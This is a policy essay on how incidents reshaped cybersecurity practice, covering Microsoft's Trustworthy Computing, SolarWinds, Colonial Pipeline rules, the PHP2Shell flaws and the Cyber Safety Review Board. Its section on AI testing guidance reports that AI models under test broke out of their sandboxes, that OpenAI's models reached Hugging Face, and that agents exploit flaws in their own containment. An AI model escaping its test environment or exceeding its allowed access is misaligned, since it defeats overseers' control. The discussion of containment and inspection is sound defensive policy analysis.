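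On 15 January 2002 Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. He told staff to choose security when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems. In February the company stopped writing new Windows code and put more than 8,000 people through security training. They then searched the existing code, part by part, for ways an attacker might get in. Microsoft had planned for the review to take about a month, but it took roughly two and cost about $100 million by the company's own estimate.

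The review also changed which Windows features were on by default. Windows Server 2003, released in April 2003, did not install IIS unless an administrator chose it, so new servers no longer ran the kind of unnoticed web server that Code Red had infected. In August 2004, a large free update to Windows XP turned on the built-in firewall by default. The firewall would have kept Blaster out of most home computers if the update had come a year earlier.

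In October 2003 Microsoft started releasing its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Until then it had released them as they became ready, and administrators complained that they could not plan their testing. From 2004 it required most of its products to go through a set of security steps called the Security Development Lifecycle. Developers had to take security training every year, work out how someone might attack a design before building it, and run tools that scan code for common mistakes. A central security team reviewed each product at the end and could delay its release.

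Much of this began before the worms. A small team had been teaching Windows developers to write safer code since about 2000, but it could not stop a product from shipping. The shock of the worms gave an existing plan the authority it had lacked, as happened with several of the public bodies.

### How customers could force the change

No court or regulator was pressing Microsoft to do this. Its licences excluded nearly all liability for faulty software, and no American law set a security standard for software. But corporate customers could delay buying the next version, and those running web servers could switch to Apache, a free alternative that already ran more of the world's websites than Microsoft's IIS. Microsoft was also trying to persuade companies to use its software to do business over the internet, which was difficult while worms were spreading through that software.

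Home users had far less choice than businesses and would probably have got much less on their own. They benefited because the home and business versions of Windows shared most of their code. It also helped that one company owned all of that code and one person could order thousands of engineers to stop their normal work.

### Evidence that it worked, and that it wore off

Microsoft's security staff later counted 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 and 62 for Windows 2000 over comparable periods after release. The drop is large, but Microsoft did the counting, and there is no comparison group. Outside researchers may also have spent less time on a new product with fewer users. The review missed some flaws, including the one Blaster exploited, which was also present in Windows Server 2003.

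Other companies copied the methods, which suggests that software makers found them useful. Oracle began releasing patches every quarter in 2005, and Adobe did the same for its PDF reader in 2009 after attackers began targeting it. Fast worms also became rarer, but Microsoft deserves only part of the credit, because criminals had discovered that quiet theft pays better than a worm everyone notices.

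The programme weakened as the pressure eased. Microsoft dissolved the Trustworthy Computing group in 2014 and moved its people into other divisions. In 2021 attackers broke into tens of thousands of email servers through flaws in Microsoft Exchange. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2024 that Microsoft had for years dismissed an employee's warnings about a weakness that Russian officers later used in the SolarWinds campaign. The same year, after Chinese spies had read American officials' email in Microsoft's cloud, the Cyber Safety Review Board found the company's security culture inadequate. In May 2024 Satya Nadella, the chief executive, repeated much of what Gates had written 22 years before, telling staff to "do security" if they had to trade it against another priority.

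The most likely explanation is that customers lost their leverage. A company could once replace its web server after a bad month, but it cannot move its email, documents and logins so readily when they all sit with one cloud provider. Microsoft kept using its methods after the group that designed them was gone, but it gave them less priority, and nobody outside the company could change that until a public investigation embarrassed it into making them a priority again.

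### A new division in Washington

The federal government responded to the same worms more slowly and less effectively. The White House's cyber strategy of February 2003 relied on companies to improve security voluntarily. Richard Clarke, the president's cyber adviser, had resigned by then, and his successor, former Microsoft security chief Howard Schmidt, left in April. In June, almost two years after Code Red, the new Department of Homeland Security set up a National Cyber Security Division, built largely from offices it had inherited. In September the department announced US-CERT, a national response team that worked with CERT/CC.

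Amit Yoran, a security entrepreneur, took charge of the division that month. He ranked several levels below the secretary and could not order other agencies to act or software companies to fix their products. He resigned in October 2004 with one day's notice. The department created a more senior cybersecurity post in 2005 and took more than a year to fill it.

GAO reported in May 2005 that the Department of Homeland Security had 13 main cybersecurity responsibilities and had not fully carried out any of them. GAO cited turnover among leaders, difficulty in hiring, unclear authority and weak relations with industry. The department's National Cyber Security Division seems to have changed little in its first years, although no one measured its effect on attacks. After several reorganisations, it became part of CISA in 2018.

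Unlike Gates, who could stop Windows from shipping, Yoran had no power to stop anything. Better leadership of the division would not have fixed this, because the strategy it worked under left the decisions to the companies. The department could have used the government's purchasing power to press software makers, as later rules for government suppliers did.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, the programming language, runs about 70 percent of websites. Volunteers and a small foundation maintain it as free software, and nobody owns it the way Microsoft owns Windows. Two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker read passwords from a server's memory and, under some conditions, run commands on the server.

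Krazit's (2026) *How the security community found the PHP flaws* reports that researchers at the security firm Calif found the flaws in August through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Calif with one of the flaws, found with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and says Wiz discovered both independently. PHP's maintainers led the repair, while companies such as Wiz and Cloudflare prepared defences for the day of the announcement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers using AI needed two weeks to turn a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers into working attacks.

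The group kept the flaws secret for about two months, intending to publish them and the patches together. Krazit judged the process a model of cooperation that broke down at the end. On 21 October, many sites went offline before the patches appeared. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that operators took them down as a precaution, so the downtime does not show that the sites had been hacked.

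Attackers had started even earlier. Amazon's decoy servers, which record attacks, picked up the first attempts on 17 October, four days before the patches (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

| Attack | Patch released | Attack began | Time owners had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, main outbreak | 18 or 26 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 or 23 days |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | Six months |
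| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 days |
| PHP2Shell, first attempts | 21 October 2026 | 17 October 2026 | None |

The last row counts attempts and the others count mass outbreaks, so the comparison is a little unfair to 2026. Jamieson O'Reilly of the Australian security firm Dvuln said that attempts rose from thousands to tens of thousands within minutes of the announcement and soon reached the millions, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026). A Dutch laboratory's sensors recorded far fewer, just over 50,000 requests from 70 countries by the morning of 26 October. Hardly any attempts were known to have succeeded by then. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that the flaws were behind an attack on a European government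 agency. A researcher at Perplexity, an AI search company, recorded 35 successful break-ins, but on decoys set up to be easy to attack.

On 26 October, CISA added both flaws to its list of those under attack and gave federal agencies until the 29th to fix them, Lake reports. Two days after the listing, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported a more serious case in which China-linked hackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network linked to the US government. That is still far fewer than 359,000 machines in a day. The advance preparation and emergency shutdowns probably helped, but the attack was also hard to make reliable. The security firm Trail of Bits says it has a version that works against ordinary servers and has not released it. If criminals build their own, the number of compromised machines could rise quickly.

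Keeping the flaws secret for two months was risky, because two teams with AI tools had already found them separately and a third team to find them might have been hostile. The attempts of 17 October are consistent with either a leak or an independent discovery. A leak would be a reason to tell fewer people next time, while an independent discovery would be a reason to publish sooner. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage procedure for flaws found with AI, in which a project's maintainers decide who learns first. Maintainers know the code best, but they are often volunteers who may not know which hospitals or banks depend on it.

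### A thousand patches a month

Microsoft fixed 570 flaws on its July 2026 patch day, up from a previous record of 206, according to Harper (2026) in *AI Helps Microsoft Smash Patch Tuesday Record With 570 Security Fixes*. It fixed about 620 in August and 972 in September, 112 of them critical. October's total passed 1,400, according to iTnews' *Microsoft floats "risk cohorts" as patch load hits record size*, and November's was about 1,093. Microsoft uses an AI system called MDASH to look for flaws in Windows, propose fixes and check them, as Endicott (2026) describes in *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do*.

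*Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026) calls September's record a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. That is right about finding and fixing flaws, but a fix protects a computer only once it is installed. Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the business computers Microsoft sampled had a given update two weeks after its release. This is faster than in 2001, when two-thirds of Code Red's victims were still unpatched after five weeks, but it is too slow for attackers who start within minutes.

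Attackers study published patches to find the flaws they fix, so Microsoft's monthly release starts a race to exploit or patch a thousand flaws at once. A repair finished the day after a release waits four or five weeks for the next one, unless Microsoft makes an exception, as it does in emergencies. myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026) calls the old monthly routine obsolete and recommends ranking flaws by danger and isolating machines that owners can't patch in time.

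Attackers never exploit most flaws, and for those a predictable update day is still useful because it lets a hospital test an update before its equipment depends on it, so "dead" goes too far. A faster track makes sense for flaws that attackers are already using, or could easily use, on machines facing the internet. CISA's June order makes roughly this distinction for federal agencies.

Patching quickly can also break systems, as November's outages may have shown. Clayton, who blamed them on patching, said that upgraded systems were "not coming back as expected in all cases," Greig and Smalley report. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University whom Lake interviewed, hopes that an AI running alongside a website will one day install urgent patches without interrupting it. AI could save the most time in testing, which now takes weeks, because an agent can run thousands of checks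 on a copy of the system overnight. But an agent that can change every server would also attract attackers looking for a way in, as SolarWinds' update system did in 2020. It would be sensible to send each patch to a small group of machines first and widen the release only if they keep working, with a person able to stop and reverse the change. Senators Cantwell and Rounds have asked Clayton for a national competition to cut the time between the discovery of a critical flaw and effective protection, which is a better target than the number of fixes.

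No such tool will help with software that nobody maintains. The Google-owned firm VirusTotal counted more than five million internet addresses running PHP, and O'Reilly said that many of them ran versions too old to be guaranteed a patch. Some owners cannot upgrade because their other programs depend on the old version. PHP also runs inside network equipment and control panels, where the owner may not know it is there, like the office workers in 2001 who did not know their computers ran a web server. The pressure that worked on Microsoft won't work here, because these owners have no supplier to threaten and PHP's maintainers have no sales to lose. Somebody has to pay for the maintenance, and the obvious candidates are the manufacturers who build free software into the products they sell, though they have not volunteered in 25 years.

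## Writing security rules after an incident

Microsoft improved its software after the worms of 2001 to 2003 because its business customers could leave. The US government is one of the world's largest buyers of software, and after the SolarWinds attack of 2020 it tried to use that buying power to make its suppliers more careful. After the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021, a federal agency gave pipeline operators direct orders. The pipeline rules have lasted, but they had to be thoroughly rewritten. The White House budget office withdrew the main rule for software suppliers in January 2026.

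### How a trusted update carried the attack

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program organisations use to monitor their whole network. Orion needs wide access to the machines it monitors, which makes it valuable to a spy. Intruders entered SolarWinds' own network as early as January 2019, according to HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents*. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

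The intruders attacked the build system, the machines that turn source code into a finished product. Their program swapped in an altered file while the system assembled Orion and then restored the original, so programmers who read the source code saw nothing wrong. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* dates the hidden code to February 2020. SolarWinds then added the digital signature that customers' computers use to recognise genuine updates, and began sending the updates out in March.

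Nearly 18,000 customers received the hidden code. It stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting the attackers, who chose which victims to pursue. They broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1% of the customers exposed. In several networks, they forged login credentials and read email in Microsoft's cloud, where they looked like ordinary staff.

By December 2020 the tampered updates had been in use for about nine months, and the intruders had first entered SolarWinds almost two years earlier. The security firm FireEye found the intruders while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools, after an unfamiliar phone was found registered to an employee's account. Senator Mark Warner complained at a hearing that the government's multibillion-dollar detection system had missed the attack (The Washington Times, 2021). The system mainly looked for signs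 of known attacks, and this one was new. Agencies had also paid little attention to the risk from suppliers. None of the 23 that GAO reviewed in 2020 had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing it, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021).

### Logs and identity checks

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, the day Colonial restarted its pipeline. Officials had been drafting it since the winter because of SolarWinds, though many people took it for a response to the Colonial attack. An executive order binds federal agencies and reaches private companies only through their government contracts. This order's many provisions included the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

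A log is a record of events on a computer or network, such as who signed in and which files they opened. After SolarWinds, some agencies could not work out what the intruders had done because they had not kept logs or had not paid their cloud provider for detailed ones. The order required agencies to keep logs and give them to CISA and the FBI on request. In August 2021 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, told agencies to keep logs searchable for a year and then store them for another 18 months.

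Logs could have shortened the nine months the Russians went undetected if somebody had been reading them, but would not have kept them out. GAO found in December 2023, after the budget office's final deadline, that three of 23 agencies had reached the top level for logging and 17 were at the lowest, which the budget office calls "not effective". The best evidence that logs help is a single case from June 2023, when the State Department noticed Chinese spies in its Microsoft email because it paid for detailed logs and its staff had written an alert for unusual access. Under pressure from CISA, Microsoft then gave more of its customers those logs at no extra charge.

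The order also gave agencies 180 days to adopt multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They also had to plan for "zero trust", a design in which the system checks every request, even from inside the network, and gives each user only the access their job requires. The budget office later set detailed zero-trust goals for agencies to meet by the end of September 2024. That autumn, officials said the large agencies were close to meeting them, but this claim was based on the agencies' own reports.

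A second proof of identity would not have stopped the Russians, because they came in through software the agencies had installed and later forged evidence that a user had already passed the check. Zero trust would probably have limited what they could do. In June 2021 CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told Senator Ron Wyden that the hidden code was harmless on networks whose firewalls blocked Orion's outgoing connections, because it could not reach the attackers. Some victims had set up their firewalls this way and suffered no further intrusion. This is unusually direct evidence that a security measure works, and the measure was old and inexpensive. The order's drafters instead asked for a redesign of every federal network, which took years and produced no public measurement of its effect on break-ins.

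### Lists of components

Most software includes components made by other people, many of them free, and buyers usually don't know which. When a component turns out to have a flaw, everyone has to find out whether they use it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a formal list of a product's components. The White House order *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021) compares it to the list of ingredients on food packaging.

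Such a list would not have helped against the SolarWinds attack. The hidden code was inside SolarWinds' own component, so an accurate list would have looked normal, and customers already knew whether they ran Orion. The lists are useful for incidents like the PHP flaws of October 2026, when many owners did not know that their network equipment contained PHP. Even then, they help only if someone has already collected them in a form that a computer can search.

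The Commerce Department published the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software, in July 2021, but the budget office let each agency decide whether to ask for one. In January 2026 its director, Russell Vought, kept the choice with agencies, writing that they "may choose" contract terms that require a supplier to provide an SBOM on request. CISA replaced the 2021 minimum with a fuller version in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*), but federal agencies still don't have to use it.

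### Suppliers' signed statements

The order's most ambitious provision concerned how companies write software. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to describe secure development practices, such as keeping build machines separate from the rest of the company's network. Suppliers would then have to sign a statement that they followed these practices. The provision was a direct response to the SolarWinds breach, in which the Russians had entered the company's build system.

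The first deadline came 37 months after the order. CISA published the form in March 2024, and agencies had to collect it by June for critical software and by September for the rest. The supplier's chief executive or a deputy had to sign it, and a company that lied risked prosecution. A supplier that could not vouch for a practice could submit a plan to fix the gap.

The form could have stopped the attack only if SolarWinds had secured its build system in order to sign it. The company's record gives reason to doubt that it would have. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds, alleging among other things that its website had for years described password and access controls that it did not follow. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let that claim proceed, and the Commission dropped the rest in November 2025, so no court ruled on whether the description was false.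 Even a company that follows every practice the form lists may sign in good faith while intruders are in its network, as they were in SolarWinds' for almost two years.

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to fix this weakness with a further order, which would have required suppliers to send CISA evidence along with their statements and CISA to check a sample of them. President Trump removed those parts in June 2025 with *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), before the checks had begun. On 23 January 2026, Vought's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) withdrew the requirement altogether. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and judge the risks themselves, and they may continue to use the form (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*,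 2026).

Vought called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and objected that it ignored insecure hardware. It was unproven, since it had applied for less than 20 months and nobody had measured its effect, but the burden is more doubtful. Steve Lipner, who helped create Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle and now directs SAFECode, an industry group, did not find the statement especially burdensome for a company with a mature security programme. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he complained instead that it covered too few of NIST's practices. Sellers may not gain much from the change. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) expects them to face more uncertainty when each agency sets its own terms.

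The withdrawal offers a chance to find out whether the form worked. If some agencies keep it and others drop it, an evaluator could compare how quickly their suppliers fix flaws. Careful agencies are probably more likely to keep the form, though, which could skew the comparison.

### Pipelines, 2021 to 2022

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline found that a ransomware gang called DarkSide had locked its office computers. The gang had used a stolen password to sign in to an old remote-access account that had no second identity check. It had not reached the pipeline's controls, but Colonial shut the pipeline down for five days because it feared the attack would spread. Drivers rushed to buy petrol, and thousands of stations ran out. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered roughly half of it.

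The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued the first emergency rules within three weeks, and they were modest. Operators had to report incidents, name someone reachable at any hour, and compare their practices with the agency's voluntary guidelines. In July the agency issued a much longer directive with specific measures and deadlines, including rules for passwords, patches and antivirus scans. The agency kept the text confidential and took no public comment, as its emergency power allowed.

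Operators and their trade associations objected that the measures suited office computers better than pipelines. Control equipment can run for decades, and restarting it to install a patch may mean stopping the flow of fuel. Some feared that following the directive exactly would make accidents more likely. The agency also had little experience, and in 2018 GAO had found only about six people in the agency's pipeline security branch. Many operators asked for permission to use other measures, which left that small staff deciding exceptions one by one.

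The agency rewrote the directive in July 2022 to specify the results operators must achieve. An operator must separate its office network from its control systems so that either can keep running safely if intruders get into the other. It must also control who has access, watch for intrusions and patch according to risk. Each operator writes a plan for doing this, which becomes binding once the agency approves it, and must test every year whether the plan works. The separation requirement addresses the problem at Colonial, which stopped the fuel because it could not be sure that its two networks were separate.

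TSA has renewed the directive since then and proposed a permanent rule in November 2024. Operators preferred the new version of the directive, but it is much less clear whether it made pipelines harder to attack. TSA keeps its inspection results confidential, so outsiders cannot compare pipelines with similar industries.

### Three choices for a rule-writer

Two other federal attempts help explain why the rules for software suppliers and pipelines fared so differently. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a memo that reinterpreted existing regulations so that inspections of water utilities would cover cybersecurity. The Defense Department had long let contractors assess their own security and was phasing in outside assessors.

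| Rule | What it demanded | Who checked | Legal basis | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline directive, 2021 | Fixed steps and deadlines | Pipeline regulator | Emergency power | Rewritten after a year |
| Pipeline directive, 2022 | Results, through a plan for each operator | Pipeline regulator | Emergency power | Renewed yearly |
| Water memo, 2023 | Cybersecurity checks during inspections | Mostly state inspectors | New reading of old regulations | Withdrawn within months |
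| Supplier statements, 2024 | Named development practices | The supplier | Executive order and contracts | Withdrawn in January 2026 |
| Defence contractor programme | Fixed list of security controls | Outside assessors for many contractors | Regulation and contracts | Next phase halted in 2026 |

Security rules can prescribe steps or outcomes. A list of steps is easy to write in a hurry and easy to check, and a small organisation can follow it without an expert, but it goes out of date and fits badly where equipment varies. Outcomes suit firms with skilled engineers if the regulator has people who can judge a plan. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), a commentary by Franklin Kramer and two co-authors, reports that roughly 45,000 American water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer. Most of those could not write a security plan worth approving. They need short instructions,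 such as to disconnect control equipment from the internet, which federal agencies recommended after Iranian hackers attacked water systems in 12 states in the summer of 2026. They also need money, and a Senate bill would provide $600 million a year and require tiered standards.

It was reasonable for the pipeline regulator to require specific steps first and outcomes a year later. In July 2021 it could not have known which measures would harm a pipeline, and it learned this from operators' complaints. It might have learned sooner if the text of the rules had been public.

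A signed statement costs little and gives an executive a personal reason to ask questions, but it can only be as accurate as the executive's knowledge. Inspection finds more, but a buyer that needs its suppliers cannot easily expel those that fail. According to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*, the Pentagon probably halted the next phase of its programme partly because businesses were struggling to meet the existing standards. Checking a random sample, as the January 2025 order intended for software, costs less than inspecting every supplier and still gives every signatory a reason to be truthful.

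TSA already had emergency power when Colonial was attacked, but EPA had no clear authority over the cybersecurity of water systems. EPA withdrew its memo after industry opposition and legal challenges. Even with clear authority, ordinary rule-making is slow. Biden's 2021 order told officials to propose standard security terms for federal contracts within months. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that a related rule, for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified data, was only nearing completion in October 2026.

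The safest sequence is an emergency order that expires unless the regulator renews it, followed by a statute that says who has the power and leaves the technical detail to regulations. The supplier statements were never backed by a statute, so one memo was enough to end them.

### Guidance on testing AI models

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for companies that train or test powerful AI agents. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that this was the federal government's most detailed advice yet on securing sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models. The advice followed break-ins that summer by models under test. Many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened.

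NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses the administration's preferred term for advanced AI, recommends that companies give an agent only the access its task requires and run it on machines they discard after one use. The agent's network connections should go through a monitored gateway, if possible only to approved addresses. Companies should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the security around them, and should be able to stop an agent quickly. The agencies also want companies to keep evidence, tell affected outsiders and notify the government.

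All of it is voluntary. Two days earlier, Senators Cantwell and Rounds had urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The White House had also made its August framework for testing models' hacking ability voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

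The agencies need to agree on what the practices cover before anyone makes them binding. The guidance defines a "control incident" as significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits, whether or not they affect an outsider. The definition excludes an agent that an attacker has hijacked with planted instructions. Four days later, NSA (2026) announced the guidance with a narrower description, limited to actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that left its test environment but reached only the company's own network would count under the guidance but perhaps not under the announcement, and companies would fight over that difference if the practices became law.

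A binding version could rely mostly on outcomes, because the few companies at the front of AI development employ excellent engineers and change their test set-ups every few months. The main outcome, that an agent under test cannot affect any system outside the test, is easy to state. The rules should still require one specific step, blocking outgoing connections to all but approved addresses. This protected the SolarWinds customers who did it, and an inspector can check it in an afternoon. It is not enough alone, because OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from an environment that was also supposed to be closed. The agencies therefore advise companies to monitor the gateway and assume that agents will find flaws.

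A signed statement would be a poor way to check, because a company may not know about the problem. In July OpenAI could have stated in good faith that its test environment was closed, and in 2020 SolarWinds could have vouched for an update it did not know was compromised. Inspection is also affordable here, because there are perhaps a dozen companies to visit instead of thousands of software suppliers.

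Choosing the inspectors is harder. The agencies suggest independent auditors. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI already rely too heavily on a few small organisations that study AI risks, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established security firms. A joint team would make sense, because security firms know how to test whether a network is closed and AI specialists know how models behave when a task is blocked. The inspectors should also test the monitoring. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against depending on AI alone.

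An executive's signature is more useful after an incident. The agencies want senior executives to hear the risks and then decide whether to restart a paused project. An executive can be held to that decision, whereas a general assurance that the tests are secure depends on facts the executive may not have.

No federal agency has emergency powers over AI testing like those TSA had over pipelines, and a new reading of an old law could fail in court as EPA's did. The quickest way to make the practices binding is through federal contracts, because the government buys services from several of the largest developers and could require the practices as a condition of sale. Contract terms would not cover developers with no federal business, and a later administration could drop them with a memo.

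Congress would therefore have to give an agency the power to inspect. It should not write the ten practices into the statute, because they will soon change. NIST gathered more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's disclosure, and published the findings in November. It plans to update its general incident response guidelines and explore new material for model developers, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

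## Investigating what went wrong

After the air-traffic network failed on 13 November 2026, the FAA, which runs it, began investigating itself. If two aircraft had collided that day, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), would have taken charge and could have found that the FAA contributed to the collision. Between 2022 and 2025 the US government tried a similar arrangement for cyber incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It produced three reports before a new administration dismissed its members. Several legislators now want a successor that would investigate incidents involving AI.

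### How the NTSB works

Five members run the NTSB. The president appoints them for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. A staff of about 400 investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and serious accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and ships.

NTSB investigators can seize wreckage and flight recorders and order people to hand over documents or testify. They cannot know every aircraft well, so they invite the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union to contribute specialists. Lawyers and insurers may not take part, and only NTSB staff write the analysis. The board's members then vote on a "probable cause" without assigning legal fault. The law bars their report from lawsuits over damages, but victims' families can still sue and use the factual records in court.

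Congress originally put the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, but the crew landed the plane and no one died. The NTSB recommended changes to the door, but the FAA let the manufacturer arrange the repairs voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died. Within a year Congress passed a law making the NTSB fully independent. The Secretary of Transportation must now answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days.

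The NTSB's recommendations are still not binding, but it publishes recipients' replies, marks each one acceptable or unacceptable, and keeps a case open for years if necessary. It reports that recipients have adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations. The adoption rate doesn't measure how many crashes were prevented, but few other advisory bodies can show even that much influence.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2025

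President Biden's order of May 2021 told the Department of Homeland Security to set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, and the department announced its 15 members in February 2022. About half were officials from agencies such as the NSA, the FBI and the Defense Department. The others came mostly from companies, including Google, Microsoft, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks. Robert Silvers, a Homeland Security official, chaired it, and Heather Adkins of Google was deputy chair. All the members had other jobs. The board could ask companies for evidence but could not compel them to provide it.

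Biden's order said the Board should review the SolarWinds attack first, but the Board never reviewed it. Officials gave it a newer problem instead and later explained that others had already studied SolarWinds closely. A thorough review would have had to examine the weaknesses in Microsoft's products that the Russians used, as well as the government's own detection system, which was run by CISA, part of the department that chose the Board's cases. There is no evidence that either subject influenced the decision, but that department had something to lose from a review, as the FAA's parent department did in 1972.

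The Board's first case was Log4j, a free component that a vast number of programs use to keep logs. Researchers disclosed a severe flaw in it in December 2021. The Board reported in July 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer, and that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on the flaw. The second report, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers and broke into some of the world's largest technology companies. The group often got in by persuading phone companies to transfer an employee's number to a phone it controlled, which let it receive login codes sent by text message. The Board advised companies to stop relying on such codes.

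### Criticism in the Senate

In January 2024, with a third review under way, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs asked three outside experts what they thought of the Board. Their testimony is in *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024).

Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company for small businesses, thought the Board's first two reports were bland. She said that if the Board had investigated the 1935 airliner crash that killed Senator Bronson Cutting, it might have concluded that the pilot flew into the ground and should not do so again. She blamed the Board's membership. An NTSB built the same way would consist of the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta Air Lines executive. Wheeler wanted an independent civilian agency with full-time investigators.

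John Miller spoke for the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 large technology companies. Its members disagreed about whether companies should have seats on the Board. Some argued that security firms see more attacks than anyone else, while others feared that a competitor with a seat might use an investigation for commercial advantage.

Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, answered the complaint about conflicts of interest most directly. He argued that everyone who understands a complex system well has probably designed, sold, bought or certified something like it, so a board with no possible conflicts would know too little to be useful. He proposed a core of full-time members and a list of substitutes with similar expertise who could replace anyone who had to step aside.

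The witnesses agreed more about how to choose cases. Miller and Herr both wanted published criteria, and Wheeler said the secrecy around selection could reduce trust. Herr also thought the Board wasted effort when it duplicated other people's work on particular groups of attackers, which is a fair objection to the Lapsus$ review. On this view, a board is most useful when a complicated system has failed and nobody else has both the access and the motive to explain why.

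Wheeler said an independent board should have subpoena power, but the existing Board should not, because a company's rivals could use the power against the company and officials could use it to regulate indirectly.

Homeland Security had tried to solve this problem a year earlier in a draft law, CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*. Only the federal members would vote on a subpoena, and two-thirds of those voting would have to agree. Evidence a company volunteered would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and regulators could not punish the company based on that evidence alone. Evidence obtained by subpoena would have no such protection, so companies would have a reason to cooperate early. Miller's members wanted both kinds of evidence protected, which would have removed that incentive.

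The draft would also have let two-thirds of the Board open a review without waiting for the Secretary or the president. But the Board could not have subpoenaed federal, state or local governments, which are often the victims, and nobody would have had to reply to its recommendations. Congress did not pass the draft.

### The Microsoft review

The Board's third report, published in April 2024, is the best evidence that the model can work for cyber incidents. It covered a Chinese group that read email in Microsoft's cloud in May and June 2023, until the State Department noticed unusual activity in its logs. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

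The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. A company's computers use these secret keys to stamp the digital passes that show a user has logged in, so anyone who holds a key can forge passes. This key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it in 2021. The company used to replace such keys by hand but stopped after a replacement caused a large outage. It did not then build a system to replace them automatically, or an alarm to warn staff that an old key was still in use. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a separate mistake let the forged passes open government and business mailboxes too.

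The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also interviewed other cloud companies and found that they had protections Microsoft lacked. Only an outsider with access to several competitors can make that comparison, and it is hard for a company to dismiss.

The Board also corrected the public record. In September 2023 Microsoft had announced that the key probably leaked through a file that a computer saved when a program crashed. In November it admitted to the Board that it had no evidence of this. It left the explanation online until March 2024, by which time the Board had asked about it repeatedly and had nearly finished its review. Nobody has established how the group got the key.

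Microsoft said in May 2024 that it would adopt the Board's recommendations. It tied part of its top executives' pay to security, automated the replacement of signing keys and moved the keys into specialised hardware. In June its president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility before a House committee for every issue the Board had raised, but he also called it a mistake to put a company's competitors on such a board. Adkins, who worked for Google, had not taken part in the review.

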